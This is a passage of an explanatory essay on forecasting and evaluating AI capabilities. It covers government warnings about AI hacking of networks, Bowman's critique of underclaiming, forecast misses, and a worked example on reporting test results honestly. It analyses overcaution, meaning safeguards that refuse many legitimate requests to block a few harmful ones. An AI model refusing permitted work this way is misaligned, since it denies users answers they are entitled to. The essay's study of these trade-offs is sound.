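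The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its estimate separate from its advice. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the test network may be more secure than many real ones. His advice was much firmer. He told organisations to fix security flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

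Analyses of AI capabilities go out of date quickly because the models are improving so fast. AISI had found that the length of hacking task that AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If this length doubles every five months, a limit that is accurate for today's models will be four times too low for the models available in ten months.

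### Underclaiming and what followed

Some researchers have made AI look weaker than it was. Bowman (2021) criticised this habit in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, which focused on people who study language systems, many of whom were reacting against hype. One of his examples was a 2017 study that altered reading-comprehension questions in ways that fooled AI systems but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on that version, but researchers kept citing the 2017 study as if it described current systems.

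Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, which dated from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent. He warned about tests that consist only of questions a particular system got wrong, because that system will score zero however good it is.

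Bowman thought it could easily backfire if researchers worried about harmful uses of AI stressed its weaknesses to discourage companies from deploying it. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't, and it may then ignore their accurate warnings that the system is biased. A low estimate meant to discourage people from relying on a system can also lead them to take too few precautions against it, and Bowman argued that society could not prepare for more powerful AI without a clear picture of what existing systems could do.

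Bowman expected upheavals over "many years or decades". Five years later, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with what people had forecast. The table shows some of the forecasts that were wrong.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
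| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

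Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd's own errors were unintentional. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also didn't appreciate that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

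The evidence is less one-sided than the table suggests. A single faster trend caused many of the misses, so they don't count as separate mistakes. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and his central forecast for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far.

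AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) mostly shows the opposite error. Four of the five predictions it had settled by August had failed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site tracks the "loudest" public predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. The two records suggest that famous promises were too optimistic about dates, while the typical forecast was too pessimistic.

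Todd's comparison supports Bowman's fear that people would be unprepared, but it doesn't show that researchers' underclaiming was the cause. Forecasters who had read only accurate papers could still have misjudged the trend.

### What overrating costs

High estimates of an enemy's missiles led to wasteful spending, so we should expect high estimates of AI's dangers to do harm too. One harm is that safeguards block legitimate users. Suppose people send a model 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its safeguards refuse 90 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the others. They will stop 90 harmful requests and 198 legitimate ones. This is justified if the model could have helped with 90 serious attacks. Otherwise, 198 people have lost a useful answer with no gain in safety, and the developer has spent money that could have gone toward a real danger.

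Developers do consider how strict safeguards affect legitimate users. Business Today reports that OpenAI avoided overly strict safeguards on GPT-5 because they might have blocked health researchers and other scientists. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes a passage saying that when OpenAI previewed the model, it wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still work efficiently under the safeguards. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI avoided some of the disruption by applying broader refusals only to users it had flagged as potentially high-risk, which again put the caution in the decision about safeguards.

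Overrating can also damage a developer's credibility. OpenAI restricted one model to vetted security teams, saying that the risk of releasing it to everyone was too high. Two weeks later, in November 2026, it put models with comparable hacking abilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. Better safeguards may have justified the change, but outsiders can't easily check. If they conclude that the first warning was exaggerated, they may take the next one less seriously. For those two weeks, unvetted companies also lacked a tool that could have helped them find their own weaknesses.

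### One test result, two cautious readings

Most companies fear a model's ability to hack, but a security firm might rely on it to find holes in its clients' networks. Suppose a model tries to break into a test network 12 times, and both the firm and the model's developer want to know whether its true success rate is above 50 percent.

The firm will replace its human testers with the model if the model's success rate is above 50 percent, and the developer will restrict access if the rate is that high. For the firm, wrongly trusting the model would leave holes open, which is nine times as bad as paying for human testers needlessly, so it should switch only if the probability that the rate is above 50 percent exceeds 90 percent. For the developer, failing to restrict a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, so it should act if that probability exceeds 10 percent.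 The table gives the probability for someone who thought all success rates equally likely before the test.

| Successful runs | Probability that the true rate is above 50% | Does the firm rely on the model? | Does the developer restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 5% | No | No |
| 4 of 12 | 13% | No | Yes |
| 6 of 12 | 50% | No | Yes |
| 8 of 12 | 87% | No | Yes |
| 9 of 12 | 95% | Yes | Yes |

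With between 4 and 8 successes, the firm treats the model as weak, while the developer treats it as strong. Both are being cautious and use the same probability. If a tester saw 6 successes but reported 9 to guard against misuse, the firm would dismiss its human testers and rely on a model that might miss half the holes. If the tester reported 3 to stop people from trusting the model too much, the developer would lift its restrictions.

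The tester should therefore report the actual result and its uncertainty. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a Chinese model's success rate at turning known software flaws into working attacks, along with a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate. Such an interval accounts for chance, but not for abilities the test failed to bring out, so readers also need to know which tools the model had and how long it could try.

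Companies also need to know about flaws in the test. Because AISI disclosed the router error, a company worried about attackers from outside can give the Zero Energy result less weight, while one worried about an intruder already inside can accept it almost as reported. AISI plans to start models both outside and inside the network in the next version, which would give each company a result for the kind of attack it is worried about.
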